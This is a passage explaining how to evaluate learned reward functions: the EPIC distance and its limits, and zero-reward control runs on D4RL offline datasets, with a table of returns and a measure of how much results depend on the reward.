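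Gleave and colleagues report that EPIC gives similar results across a range of transition sets, and they recommend a broad set that includes everything realistic. They also prove that if the EPIC distance between two rewards is small, optimising the wrong one loses only a limited amount of return. But the limit depends on a ratio like C in the earlier calculation, so the guarantee doesn't apply if the set leaves out transitions that an optimal policy for either reward would reach.

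A broad set also has a drawback for a learned reward. According to *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), EPIC's first stage uses random states, so it evaluates the reward outside the reward's training distribution, where the learned values are inaccurate. A large distance doesn't necessarily mean that a policy trained on the reward will be bad. In a 10-by-10 grid, McKinney and colleagues found that the distance grew when the original policy trained beyond 400,000 steps, but new policies trained on those rewards did no worse.

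When a real task has no true reward to compare against, Gleave and colleagues suggest using a stand-in learned from a large set of human labels, or comparing reward models trained in different ways and trusting those that agree. As with ensembles, agreement is weak evidence if the models share training data.

### A control run without a learned reward

A policy's success can also be misleading, because the robot might have done just as well without the learned reward. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) tested this on 17 D4RL datasets in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They replaced every reward with either zero or the dataset's average reward, then trained policies with a standard offline algorithm. The table shows average returns over three runs for four of the datasets.

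| Dataset | True reward | Average everywhere | Zero everywhere | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 4,138 | 3,935 | 3,830 | −286 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 1,046 | 1,127 | 955 | 18 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 468 | 511 | 493 | −286 |
| Maze, medium | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |

On the first three datasets, a reward that contained no information about the task worked about as well as the true one. With zero rewards, the algorithm imitates the recorded behaviour, which can be enough if that behaviour is good. The expert result is harder to interpret because, even with the true reward, the algorithm scored far lower on expert data than on medium-replay data, so it may have learned poorly from all three rewards. In the maze, the recordings lead to many different goals, so training the policy to reach the right one required the true reward.

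Shin and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement depends on the reward:

(true − best trivial) / (true − worst trivial).

The trivial results are those for zero rewards, average rewards and a random policy. The measure is 86% for the maze and 5% for HalfCheetah medium-replay. The main experiments used the five datasets that reached about 20% or more, a threshold chosen to leave enough room for a learned reward to help.

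Anyone testing a learned reward offline should therefore repeat the policy training with zero rewards, using the same data, algorithm and number of runs. If the two policies do equally well, the experiment gives almost no evidence about the quality of the learned reward. If the policy trained on the learned reward does worse, that reward is misleading the training. In the earlier human-label results for Hopper medium-replay, the transformer's high score may come largely from the recordings, while the plain network's reward, which led to a far lower score, may have been worse than no reward. Those results used a different offline algorithm, so only a control run with that algorithm could confirm this.

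Shin and colleagues' own pilot study is more convincing because the control results on the same maze were poor. With preferences from six participants, their best version scored 122.6, compared with 134.6 with the true reward and 34.5 with zero rewards.
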